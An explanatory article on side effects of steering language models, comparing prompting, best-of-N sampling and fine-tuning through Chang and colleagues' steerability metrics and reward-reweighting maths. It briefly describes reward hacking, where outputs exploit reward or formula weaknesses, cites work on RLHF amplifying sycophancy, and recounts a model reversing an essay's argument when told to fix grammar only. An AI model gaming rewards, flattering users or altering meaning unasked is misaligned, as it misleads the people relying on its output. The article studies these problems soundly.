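# Side effects of steering language model outputs: prompting, best-of-N sampling and fine-tuning compared

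## Three ways to steer a language model, and what can go wrong

Steering a language model means deliberately changing properties of the text it produces, such as length, tone or reading level. A user can steer by rewording the prompt, the text the model receives as input. A developer can generate several outputs and keep the best one (best-of-N sampling), or train the model further (fine-tuning). With any of these methods, changing one property often causes unrequested changes to others, which researchers call side effects.

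*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models rewrite texts, opens with the request "Make this harder to read". The rewrite tends to be more formal as well as harder to read, although the request did not mention formality. A text can become harder to read without becoming more formal. Suppose the original reads "We got to the museum late. We skipped the café." The rewrite "We got to the museum so ridiculously late that we just skipped the café, which I'd been going on about since breakfast" is longer and harder to read, but still conversational. The rewrite "Our delayed arrival at the museum necessitated the omission of the café visit" is also harder to read, but it is more formal than the original.

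A teacher who wanted more demanding practice material in a friendly voice would have to repair the second version by hand. Requests like this are common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that writing is the most common work-related use of the chatbot. According to a Harvard summary of the study, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those writing requests were for changes to an existing text. People who ask for such changes have already chosen most of the text's properties.

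People do notice when those properties are lost. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had 100 people write a short essay, 55 of them with access to a model. Participants who let the model write much of the text were significantly more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. These participants had the model draft text, but the study also had three commercial models revise 86 existing student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for such cars. Told to correct only grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, yet kept the conclusion that America was not ready and dropped the "perhaps". The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often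 such changes occur. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports a milder change in personal narratives, which had fewer first-person pronouns and longer words after models rewrote them.

Developers face the same problem when they write the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 127 research papers on conversational agents and counted the style words in the agents' prompts. Of 342 agents, 177 had exactly one style word, such as "friendly" or "concise". A developer who writes "concise" probably wants short answers from an agent that still seems to know its subject, but the paper's title suggests that the agent may seem less expert.

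### Side effects and two other failures

In the museum example, reading difficulty is the target attribute, the property the user asked to change. Formality is an untargeted attribute, which the user wanted to leave as it was. A side effect is a change that steering causes in an untargeted attribute. Cho and colleagues define side effects in chatbots slightly more narrowly, as unintended and unexpected shifts in a style other than the one in the prompt. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) use "steering trade-offs" to mean much the same thing in *AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit from IBM.

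Whether a change counts as "unrequested" is a matter of judgement. Someone who asks for a text half as long should expect it to contain fewer examples. Chang and colleagues reduce the need for such judgements by measuring four attributes that a writer can, at least in theory, vary one at a time: reading difficulty, formality, diversity of vocabulary, and length.

The word "causes" is also awkward because it requires a baseline. For rewriting, the obvious baseline is the source text. A chatbot's reply has no source text, so Cho and colleagues compare it with the reply the same model gives when the prompt contains no style word. The two baselines can give different results. For example, a model told only to "rewrite this" may well change the formality a little, and a comparison with the source text will attribute that change to whatever the user asked for.

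A model can also miss the target itself. A user who asks for a slightly harder text may get one that reads like a statute, and a user who asks for a much harder one may get the original with two words replaced. Chang and colleagues call this miscalibration, and it can occur even when formality doesn't change. A user who got too little change can ask for "much harder" instead of "harder", but that won't protect the tone and may make it worse.

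The model may also fail outright by refusing, repeating a phrase in a loop, or writing about something else. An unrelated text may still score well on a reading-difficulty formula if it is difficult enough. Chang and colleagues therefore use a second model to flag rewrites that do not match their source, have a person review the flags, and exclude the failures from the measurements.

### What each method changes

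A language model does not store one answer per prompt. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text $y$, given a prompt $x$, is the product of these steps, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

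Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over texts, and each output is a draw from it. Attributes such as formality also have distributions, so for a given prompt, perhaps seven in ten outputs are formal.

Miehling and colleagues sort steering methods by where they intervene. Prompting replaces the prompt $x$ and leaves the model's parameters $\theta$ alone, while fine-tuning replaces $\theta$. Best-of-N sampling keeps both and changes how the output is drawn from the distribution. Another family, activation steering, alters the model's internal signals while it computes an answer, and is not compared here.

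**Prompting** changes the text the model conditions on when it generates an output. The user might write "make this harder to read" or spell out the edits ("combine shorter sentences into longer ones"). The user can also add a negative prompt (an instruction to change nothing else) or examples of the desired output. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats such examples as evidence from which an ideal model would infer the intended task and shift its probabilities accordingly. Real models only approximate this, and even the order of the examples can matter. The effect of any prompt depends on what the model has learned to associate with its words.

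**Best-of-N sampling** filters the draws. The model produces $N$ outputs for the same prompt, a scoring rule gives each a number, and the user sees only the output with the highest score. That number is the reward, written $r(x, y)$:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_N \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling doesn't change the model, so however large $N$ is, it can only find texts that the model already produces sometimes. If one draw in fifty is harder to read and still conversational, four draws will include at least one such text about 8% of the time, and 128 draws about 92% of the time.

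The reward can come from a readability formula, a program that checks an answer, or a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict human preferences. In the usual recipe for a reward model, described by Liu and colleagues, people compare pairs of responses, and training fits $r$ so that the probability of preferring one response over the other depends on the difference between their rewards. The resulting reward is an estimate, and an output can score highly by exploiting its weaknesses without being any better. This is commonly called reward hacking, a term Sriraman and Block (2026) use in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. More draws give more chances to hit such a weakness, so *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives rules for choosing $N$ instead of simply raising it.

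**Fine-tuning** changes the distribution itself by adjusting the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with example responses and adjusts $\theta$ to make those responses more probable, by maximising the sum of $\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the examples. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples have in common, including properties the developer never thought about. Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning needs no example responses. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues point out that developers want this option because tone or politeness is hard to capture in a single correct answer, and people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

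### How far the model has moved

RL on the reward alone goes wrong. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that pure maximisation collapses the model into a degenerate distribution, since the best strategy is to put all the probability on whatever scores highest. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, the model as it was before steering. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi$ for the steered distribution and $\pi_0$ for the base model's:

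$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over texts drawn from the steered model $\pi$, of the logarithm of each text's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under the original model $\pi_0$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

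KL divergence measures how far a steered model has moved from the base model, but not whether it moved in the requested direction. Suppose a base model's rewrites fall equally into four kinds: hard and formal, hard and informal, easy and formal, easy and informal. A user asks for harder texts. One steered model now writes only the two hard kinds, and another writes only the two formal kinds, each in equal shares. If nothing changes within each kind, the divergence from the base model is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in both cases. The first model did what the user wanted, while the second left difficulty unchanged and only made the texts more formal, which is a side effect. A small KL divergence does still limit how large side effects can get.

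The full objective of KL-regularised RL is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Fan derives the distribution that solves it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each of the base model's probabilities is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, if one text scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Two texts with equal reward keep their old proportions. So if the reward measures only reading difficulty, it does not favour the conversational hard text over the stiff one, and the base model's probabilities determine which is more likely. The same holds for best-of-N sampling, where the choice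 between samples with equal scores is random. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) notes that the two methods are asymptotically equivalent under some assumptions. Fan cautions that practical training runs need not reach the ideal solution, so the formula shows what the objective favours but does not predict how a particular model will behave.

A developer can also include the other attributes in the reward. Chang and colleagues do this in both best-of-N sampling and RL. Their reward rises as the output gets closer to the requested text on every attribute they measure, including those that should not change.

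### Terms of comparison

Any comparison of the methods has to measure both how much the target changes and how much everything else changes. A model that returns the source text unchanged has no side effects, but it also fails to make the requested change. A prompt that barely changes the target may look equally harmless because it does so little.

The three methods use compute at different times. A longer prompt adds a few tokens to each request. Best-of-N sampling generates $N$ outputs for every request and requires a scoring rule to choose among them. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once and requires access to the weights or to a provider's training service, but each answer afterward takes about as much compute as before. In Chang and colleagues' work, the main training runs took six GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while a best-of-128 experiment took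 up to eight GPU-hours. Training therefore took as much compute as about eighteen such experiments, so which method uses less overall depends on the number of requests.

The methods also differ in how long their effects last. A prompt works only while it remains in the model's input, so deleting it ends both the intended change and the side effects. The effects of best-of-N sampling also end once the user goes back to single samples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the new weights apply to every later request, including those unrelated to the target. For example, a model fine-tuned to write more formal emails may also write more formal jokes, and a user who asks for a joke has no version from the original model to compare it with.

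## Measuring side effects in a space of text attributes

Chang and colleagues measure side effects by giving every text a set of coordinates, one for each attribute they track. If they tracked only reading difficulty and formality, each text would be a point on a plane, with difficulty on one axis and formality on the other. A user's request is also a point in this space, which they call the goal space, and it marks where the rewrite should land. The space works the same way with four attributes.

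An earlier paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, used rewriting tasks to measure how well models follow users' goals. Chang and colleagues published the current framework in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference.

### Splitting the error

Three points describe each rewrite. The source text is at $\mathbf{z}_0$, the request at $\mathbf{z}^*$ and the model's output at $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the output:

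$$\text{steering error} = \|\mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}}\|_2$$

A large steering error could come from too little change in difficulty or from an unrequested change in formality. To tell these apart, Chang and colleagues split the error into a part that lies along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the arrow of length one that points from the source toward the request, and let $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}}$ be the error. Then

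$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{u}|}{\|\mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0\|_2}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|\mathbf{e} - (\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}\|_2}{\|\hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0\|_2}$$

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change. It is the same whether the model overshoots or undershoots by a given amount. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction divided by the size of the change the model actually made. Zero is the best value for both, so a high orthogonality is bad despite its name.

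Suppose a user wants to make a text harder without changing its formality. In (difficulty, formality) coordinates, the source text is at (0.4, 0.4) and the requested text is at (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6).

- The output is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$.
- The user asked for a change of 0.3 and the output is 0.1 short of it, so miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$.
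- The model moved the text by $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$ in total, and the error at right angles is 0.2, so orthogonality is $0.2/0.28 \approx 0.71$.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle (45° here) between the requested movement and the actual one. It is 0 if the text moves straight toward the request and 1 if it moves at right angles to it. The sine of 180° is also 0, so a model that makes the text easier when the user asked for harder gets an orthogonality of 0, the best possible score, as long as formality doesn't change. But its miscalibration is high, for example 2 if it moves difficulty from 0.4 to 0.1 instead of 0.7.

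Because orthogonality is a proportion, it also doesn't depend on how far the text moved. A model that changed the text less might have returned one at (0.5, 0.5). Orthogonality would again be 0.71, although formality rose by only 0.1. Miscalibration would be worse, at 0.67, but steering error would still be 0.22. The model that moved the text further got closer on difficulty but added more unwanted formality, and the two effects cancelled out. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility when they explain why miscalibration and orthogonality can both improve while the median steering error does not.

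### The four attributes

**Reading difficulty** is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which J. P. Kincaid and colleagues derived in 1975 for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. It estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The two short sentences about the museum in the previous section score at grade 1.7. The conversational rewrite scores 10.2 because its 22 words, though mostly short, form a single sentence. The stiff rewrite has only 13 words but scores 13.1 because they average two syllables each. Longer sentences or longer words can therefore raise the grade. The formula doesn't measure how rare the words are or whether the argument makes sense.

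**Formality** is a score from Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*. Their idea is that formal language depends less on context. "I'll see him tomorrow" is clear only to someone who knows who is speaking, about whom, and on what day. "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999" is clear to anyone. Linguists call words such as "I", "him" and "tomorrow" deictic, meaning that their reference depends on the situation. Rating every word in the language for this would take a very long time, so Heylighen and Dewaele count parts of speech instead:

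$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles} - \text{pronouns} - \text{verbs} - \text{adverbs} - \text{interjections} + 100\big)$$

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. Verbs count as informal because their tense ties them to a particular time. The phrase "the destruction of a building" has no verb, and it is more formal than "they destroyed a building". (Chang and colleagues swap the labels "deictic" and "non-deictic" in their appendix, but their formula is the same.)

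The score orders genres sensibly. In the Dutch texts that Heylighen and Dewaele examined, speech averaged 42 and writing 62, with novels at 52 and newspapers at 68. They call the measure coarse-grained, and it can misjudge a single sentence. The formal request "We respectfully request that you kindly withdraw" would score below 10 because it consists almost entirely of pronouns, verbs and adverbs. The two linguists later warned that a sample probably needs "a few hundred words" to be minimally reliable, according to the documentation of *formality*, a software function that computes the score. Chang and colleagues accept texts as short as 50 words, so some of their formality scores must be noisy.

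**Diversity of vocabulary** is scored with the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) rather than the number of different words divided by the total number of words. That ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. A user who asked only for a shorter text would therefore appear to get a more diverse vocabulary as a side effect, when the change could be an artefact of the text's length.

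MTLD avoids this by cutting the text into chunks. A program reads from the start and keeps a running ratio of different words to total words. When the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, it ends the chunk and starts a new one. In "the dog saw the cat and the", the third "the" brings the ratio to five different words out of seven, or 0.714, so the chunk ends there. MTLD is the average length of the chunks, which is higher for more varied text.

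*MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, a validation study of several lexical diversity indices, found that only MTLD did not vary with text length. It still advises using more than one index, because different indices seem to capture different things. Bestgen adds in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* that indices designed to solve the length problem are still sensitive to a parameter the analyst has to choose, such as the threshold in MTLD.

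**Length** is simply the word count.

These raw scores have very different scales, because one more grade level is a big change in difficulty but one more word is almost no change in length. Chang and colleagues therefore compute all four scores for a large collection of human-written texts. For each attribute, they set the 2.5th percentile to 0 and the 97.5th percentile to 1, and rescale linearly in between. Scores below this range count as 0, and scores above it count as 1.

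| Attribute | Raw score at 0 | Raw score at 1 | A change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 | 1 grade |
| Formality (F-score) | 40.4 | 69.1 | 2.9 points |
| Diversity of vocabulary (MTLD) | 44.8 | 128.5 | 8.4 words per chunk |
| Length (words) | 78 | 1,509 | 143 words |

The rescaling determines how much each attribute counts in the steering error. One extra grade level counts about as much as 143 extra words. This ratio comes from how widely the two attributes vary across the collection, and nobody has asked readers whether the two changes feel equally large.

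The cut-offs also hide some changes. In one of the study's examples, a Reddit post begins "well this happened last night past midnight". A model asked to make it more formal and easier to read wrote that "the aforementioned incident transpired last night". The reading grade rose from 6.0 to 13.2, which is past the top of the scale and so gets a coordinate of 1. A rewrite at grade 20 would have got the same coordinate.

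### Building the test

The collection has 8,303 texts from four sources: 2,996 news articles, 2,903 passages from novels and other books, 2,116 Reddit posts about embarrassing experiences, and 288 recaps of television episodes. Chang and colleagues kept texts between 50 and 2,048 words long. They set the lower limit because MTLD is not considered valid on shorter texts, and the upper one to keep down the cost of generating rewrites. They also added full stops to the ends of Reddit paragraphs that lacked them, because the program would otherwise have treated whole paragraphs as single sentences and scored casual posts as very hard to read.

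They drew 64 source texts from the collection and wrote 32 requests for each, 2,048 in total. They call this test a steerability probe. For each request, they picked three of the four attributes at random and moved each up or down by between 0.1 and 0.7. The fourth should keep its original value. They only made requests that fit inside the scale, so the formality of a text at 0.8, for example, could go up by at most 0.2.

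A template turns the coordinates into a verbal instruction, such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", and the model receives only that instruction. The template adds "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and it shuffles the order of the attributes. Since "more formal" could stand for either 0.25 or 0.45, Chang and colleagues sort both the requested and the actual changes into the bins that the modifiers define before they compute the scores. A model that changes formality by 0.45 when the requested change was 0.25 is therefore not penalized.

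The bins don't remove every mismatch between the words and the numbers. For a 200-word text, "longer" with no modifier means a change of 0.2 to 0.5, which is 286 to 716 extra words. Most people who ask for a longer version would be surprised to get 600 words, but a model that adds a sensible 100 words counts as undershooting. The mismatch mostly affects miscalibration, and Chang and colleagues expect some miscalibration to remain because models may read "slightly" and "much" differently.

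### Why the requests are spread evenly

Chang and colleagues sampled goals evenly across the space of text attributes, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. Collecting real chatbot requests would have been easier, but real requests are lopsided. Many users want a text that is longer and more formal, and few want one that is shorter and more formal. If attributes tend to move together in a model's outputs, the common requests are the easy ones, and a test made of them would make the model look better than it is.

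The source texts need the same treatment, since most human writing clusters in a few regions of the space. Chang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the coordinates of real texts from coordinates drawn evenly at random. They sampled each text with weight $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that its coordinates belong to a real text. A text in a crowded region might have $p = 0.9$ and a weight of 0.11, while a text in a sparse region with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 1. Without this correction, scores were similar but very slightly worse.

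Because the sampling is even, the average score does not describe a typical user's experience. Chang and colleagues searched public chat logs and found real requests to change each of the four attributes, though for diversity of vocabulary only the search word "repetitive" turned up any. Such requests therefore exist, but the search doesn't measure how common they are. The test also has fewer texts than its 2,048 requests suggest, because a single source text, even an odd one, enters the results 32 times.

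A second, simpler test uses only reading difficulty and formality, and each request names one of them. It has 64 source texts with 16 requests each. Steering errors from the two tests are not directly comparable, because distances tend to grow with the number of attributes. The largest possible distance is 2 in the four-attribute space and about 1.41 in the two-attribute space. In the four-attribute space, a program that picks random levels for every attribute has a median steering error of 0.77.

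### When the model copies the source

Some models return the source text unchanged. The output is then at the same point as the source, so the steering error equals the whole requested change and miscalibration is 1. Orthogonality becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Chang and colleagues treat copying as a trivial way to minimise orthogonality, so in their results a copied text counts as having no side effects.

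Counting copies this way distorts averages. If a model has an orthogonality of 0.7 on every text it rewrites but copies one source in five, its average drops to 0.56. It then looks better than a model that never copies, although its rewrites are no cleaner. The base model in the reinforcement-learning experiment did copy some of its sources, which complicates comparing it with the trained model.

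Near-copies distort orthogonality in the other direction. If a model changes one word and formality shifts by 0.01 while difficulty stays the same, the unbinned orthogonality jumps from 0 to 1, the worst possible score, even though the rewrite is almost harmless. Orthogonality is therefore hard to interpret without the miscalibration score beside it, and a count of copied texts also helps.

### When only part of the request succeeds

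Suppose a user asks the model to make a text harder and more formal, moving it from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6). The model makes it harder but doesn't change its formality, so the output is at (0.6, 0.2). The requested movement is diagonal and the actual one is along the difficulty axis, so the angle between them is 45° and orthogonality is 0.71.

That is the same score as in the first example, where the model added unrequested formality. Here the model made only one of the two requested changes, but it caused no side effects.

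The two cases look alike because orthogonality measures departure from the requested direction. When a request names one attribute, any departure must come from a change in an untargeted attribute, but when it names several, the departure can also come from some requested changes working better than others.

Every request in the main probe names three of the four attributes, so a side effect can occur only in the fourth. Suppose the user asks for equal changes in all three. If the model makes two of them perfectly and skips the third, orthogonality is 0.58. If it makes only one, orthogonality is 0.82, although the fourth attribute has not moved in either case. The best model's median orthogonality on this probe, 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B, lies between those two values, so on its own it could come from side effects, uneven fulfilment, or both.

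Uneven fulfilment is still a failure for a user who wanted a text that was both harder and more formal. It may have the same cause as side effects. If difficulty and formality tend to rise together in a model's outputs, a request to raise one and lower the other will be hard to fulfil. But the remedy may differ, because a user who got only one of two requested changes can ask again for the other, while a user whose text became stiff has to undo a change they didn't ask for.

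Two kinds of evidence avoid the ambiguity. The first is direct observation of the untargeted attribute. Chang and colleagues plot how formality changes when a request mentions difficulty but not formality. The second is a test with one requested attribute, such as their two-attribute test. These results deserve more weight than the orthogonality scores from the main probe when estimating the size of side effects proper.

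### Formulas or judges

This approach depends on the four formulas measuring something that readers would recognise. To check this, Chang and colleagues gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B source texts paired with their rewrites, in random order, and asked which version was harder to read, more diverse in its language, more verbose and more formal. They then compared its answers with the formulas' results.

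| Attribute | Agreement between judge and formula |
|---|---|
| Length | 84.1% |
| Formality | 73.3% |
| Reading difficulty | 73.2% |
| Diversity of vocabulary | 67.0% |

Random guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the formulas and the judge measure related things, though only loosely. On length, the judge disagreed with the word count in about one pair in six, even though a word count is always right about which text has more words. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the wording of the question, because a long text needn't be verbose, and the rest is presumably error by the judge. So the disagreements about formality and difficulty can't all be blamed on the formulas. But the judge is a small model assessing its own rewrites, and its agreement with the formulas is no substitute for that of human readers.

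The same judge also flagged unrelated rewrites, and Chang and colleagues checked its flags by hand. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge flagged 41 of 2,048 rewrites, and the reviewer overruled 40 of those flags. For o1-mini, which often refused or stopped partway, the judge flagged 23, and the reviewer overruled only one. In the main results, the reviewer removed at most six rewrites per model, so without the review, wrong flags would have harmed the results more than bad rewrites did.

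Chang and colleagues chose formulas because anyone can recompute them and get the same answer. If a formula gives a higher formality score, the mix of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech has changed. A judge might give a higher score because it associates difficult texts with formal ones. That would be a serious flaw in a study of side effects, since the judge could add the correlation that the study is meant to detect in the rewriting model.

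Formulas are open to reward hacking. For example, adding "like", "totally" and "you know" throughout an article lowers its formality score. It also makes the sentences longer, which raises the reading grade, although few people would find the text difficult.

Many attributes, such as friendliness and apparent expertise, have no formula, so Cho and colleagues have a judge compare pairs of chatbot replies instead. The four coordinates also don't measure changes in meaning. The filter for unrelated rewrites only checks whether two texts could describe the same event or story, so it would probably have passed the rewrite in which Claude Haiku reversed the argument of the student essay on self-driving cars. Chang and colleagues describe their formulas as illustrative and say that well-validated learned measures could replace them. Their open code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language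 models*, already accepts other attributes and source texts, though it lists both features as undocumented.

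## Why changing one attribute moves others

When a user asks for a harder text and gets one that is also more formal, there are at least four possible causes. The same edits may raise the scores for both difficulty and formality. Difficult texts may tend to be formal in the human writing that the model learned from. The model may link the two attributes in ways that human writers don't. If a developer used a reward to select outputs or train the model, the reward may have been higher for formal text. More than one of these causes can affect the same rewrite.

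### Measures that respond to the same edit

The reading-grade formula uses sentence length and syllables, while the formality formula uses parts of speech. Replacing pronouns with nouns raises the formality score. It also tends to raise the reading grade, because pronouns such as "I" and "she" usually have one syllable and the nouns that replace them are often longer.

This happened when Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to make the Reddit post from the previous section more formal and easier to read. The model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "an acquaintance from high school". Across the excerpt, pronouns fell from 20.9% of the words to 8.7%, and nouns rose from 8.8% to 22.0%. The average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which adds $11.8 \times 0.6 \approx 7.1$ grades. Sentence length hardly changed, so the longer words account for almost all of the rise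 in difficulty.

The model could have offset the longer words with shorter sentences. Each word removed from the average sentence lowers the grade by 0.39, so offsetting 7.1 grades would require cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to about four. If the average word had grown only to 1.4 syllables, sentences of about 13 words would have been short enough. So a writer can vary difficulty and formality separately up to a point, but extreme combinations are hard for anyone to write.

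### Attributes that go together in human writing

Legal judgments and research papers are usually both difficult and formal. A rambling message to a friend can also score as difficult because its sentences run on, but a model has probably seen fewer rewrites in that style. Several of the four attributes are positively correlated in Chang and colleagues' source texts.

Such correlations matter most for prompting. The words "harder to read" make continuations more likely if they resemble the texts that followed similar words in training. One way to picture this is to suppose that the model first settles on a kind of text $k$ and then writes a text $y$ of that kind. The average of an attribute $a$, given the prompt $x$, is then

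$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}[a \mid x, k]$$

Suppose a model asked to "make this harder to read" produces something like an academic paper 90% of the time, with an average formality of 0.8, and something like a rambling message 10% of the time, with an average formality of 0.3. The average formality of the rewrites is then 0.75. If the source text was at 0.4, formality has risen by 0.35, although the user didn't mention it. Adding "keep it conversational" limits this rise to the extent that it makes the rambling message more likely. These numbers are invented, and a real model need not sort texts into kinds, but the example shows how an instruction about one attribute can change others even when no reward is involved.

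### The pattern in rewriting experiments

Chang and colleagues drew a flow diagram of how Llama-3.3-70B rewrote texts when a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. Difficulty is on the horizontal axis and formality on the vertical one, and arrows show how the rewrites moved from their source texts. The arrows flow from the lower left, where texts are easy and informal, to the upper right, where they are hard and formal. They would be horizontal if the model had left formality unchanged.

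The vertical movement is a side effect, but the word "harder" may not be its only cause. Requests in the four-attribute test cover three attributes, so they also included changes to length and vocabulary diversity, which may have affected formality too.

Chang and colleagues tested whether this link makes some requests harder to fulfil. They sorted the requests that named both attributes into correlated ones, such as "harder to read and more formal", and anti-correlated ones, such as "harder to read and less formal". Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.404 on the correlated requests and 0.535 on the anti-correlated ones. GPT-4.1, a 70B DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B had the same pattern.

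The models handle one direction worse than the other, but this gap could have several causes. Models may have learned the link from human writing, or English vocabulary may make the anti-correlated requests harder for any writer. Comparing the models with people rewriting the same texts would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

### Correlations the model adds

Chang and colleagues looked for correlations that come from the model itself. They took all the rewrites from their best-of-128 experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, including those that selection had rejected. There were 128 rewrites for each of 2,048 requests, or up to 262,144 texts. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that predicts each attribute of a rewrite from the source text and the requested changes, with a separate baseline for each source. The residual is the difference between an attribute's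 actual value and its predicted value, so a rewrite with a positive formality residual is more formal than the regression predicts from its source and instructions.

Chang and colleagues then correlated the residuals, to see for example whether unexpectedly difficult rewrites also tend to be unexpectedly formal. Many correlations in the source texts had the opposite sign in the residuals. They conclude that the model shifts the correlations between attributes, so steering failures may come from the model as well as from its training data.

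The rewrites clearly don't just reproduce the correlations in the source texts, but the cause of the difference is much less certain. The test has only 64 source texts, which the researchers sampled to cover the space evenly, so correlations among them are a poor guide to those in the model's training data. The comparison also mixes two levels. Correlations across source texts compare different texts, such as a news article and a Reddit post, while the residuals mostly compare rewrites of the same text. The sign of a correlation could differ between these levels for human writers too. For example, news articles may be longer and harder to read than Reddit posts, but a journalist who adds explanations to an article may make it longer and easier to read. Showing that the model adds something human writers don't would require many human rewrites of the same texts under the same instructions.

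The residuals also exclude the consistent part of the side effect. If "harder to read" raised formality by 0.2 every time, the regression would attribute that rise to the instruction, and none of it would appear in the residuals. The current in the flow diagram may be largely this consistent part, so a change of sign in the residuals doesn't contradict it.

### A common rule for selection and reinforcement learning

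Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning depend on a more specific correlation, the one between an attribute and the reward among the model's outputs for a given prompt. The opening section gave the formula for the ideal result of KL-regularised RL. With $\eta = 1/\beta$ as the strength of the reweighting, it reads

$$p_\eta(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z(\eta)}, \qquad Z(\eta) = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}$$

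To find how the average of an attribute $a$ changes, differentiate with respect to $\eta$. The derivative of $\log Z(\eta)$ is the average reward $\mathbb{E}_\eta[r]$, so each probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, p_\eta(y) = p_\eta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r]\big)$$

Outputs with above-average reward gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying by $a(y)$ and summing over all outputs gives

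$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_\eta[a] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[a\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[a]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(a, r)$$

The average of any attribute changes at a rate equal to that attribute's covariance with the reward. For example, if formal outputs tend to have higher rewards, formality will rise even if the reward function doesn't measure it.

Suppose the four kinds of rewrite from the opening section get a reward of 1 if the text is hard and 0 if it is easy. If all four kinds are equally common, formality has no covariance with the reward, and the share of formal texts stays at 50% however strong the reweighting. If hard, formal texts and easy, informal texts each make up 40% of outputs, and the other two kinds 10% each, the covariance is 0.15. With $\eta = 1$, reweighting then raises the share of hard texts from 50% to 73% and the share of formal texts from 50% to 64%.

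Best-of-N sampling reweights outputs too, with a different factor. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than $y$. The model's user sees $y$ only if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$ if there are no ties, and $y$ could have been any of the $N$ draws. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the corresponding rule:

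$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[a] - \mathbb{E}_0[a] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(a,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

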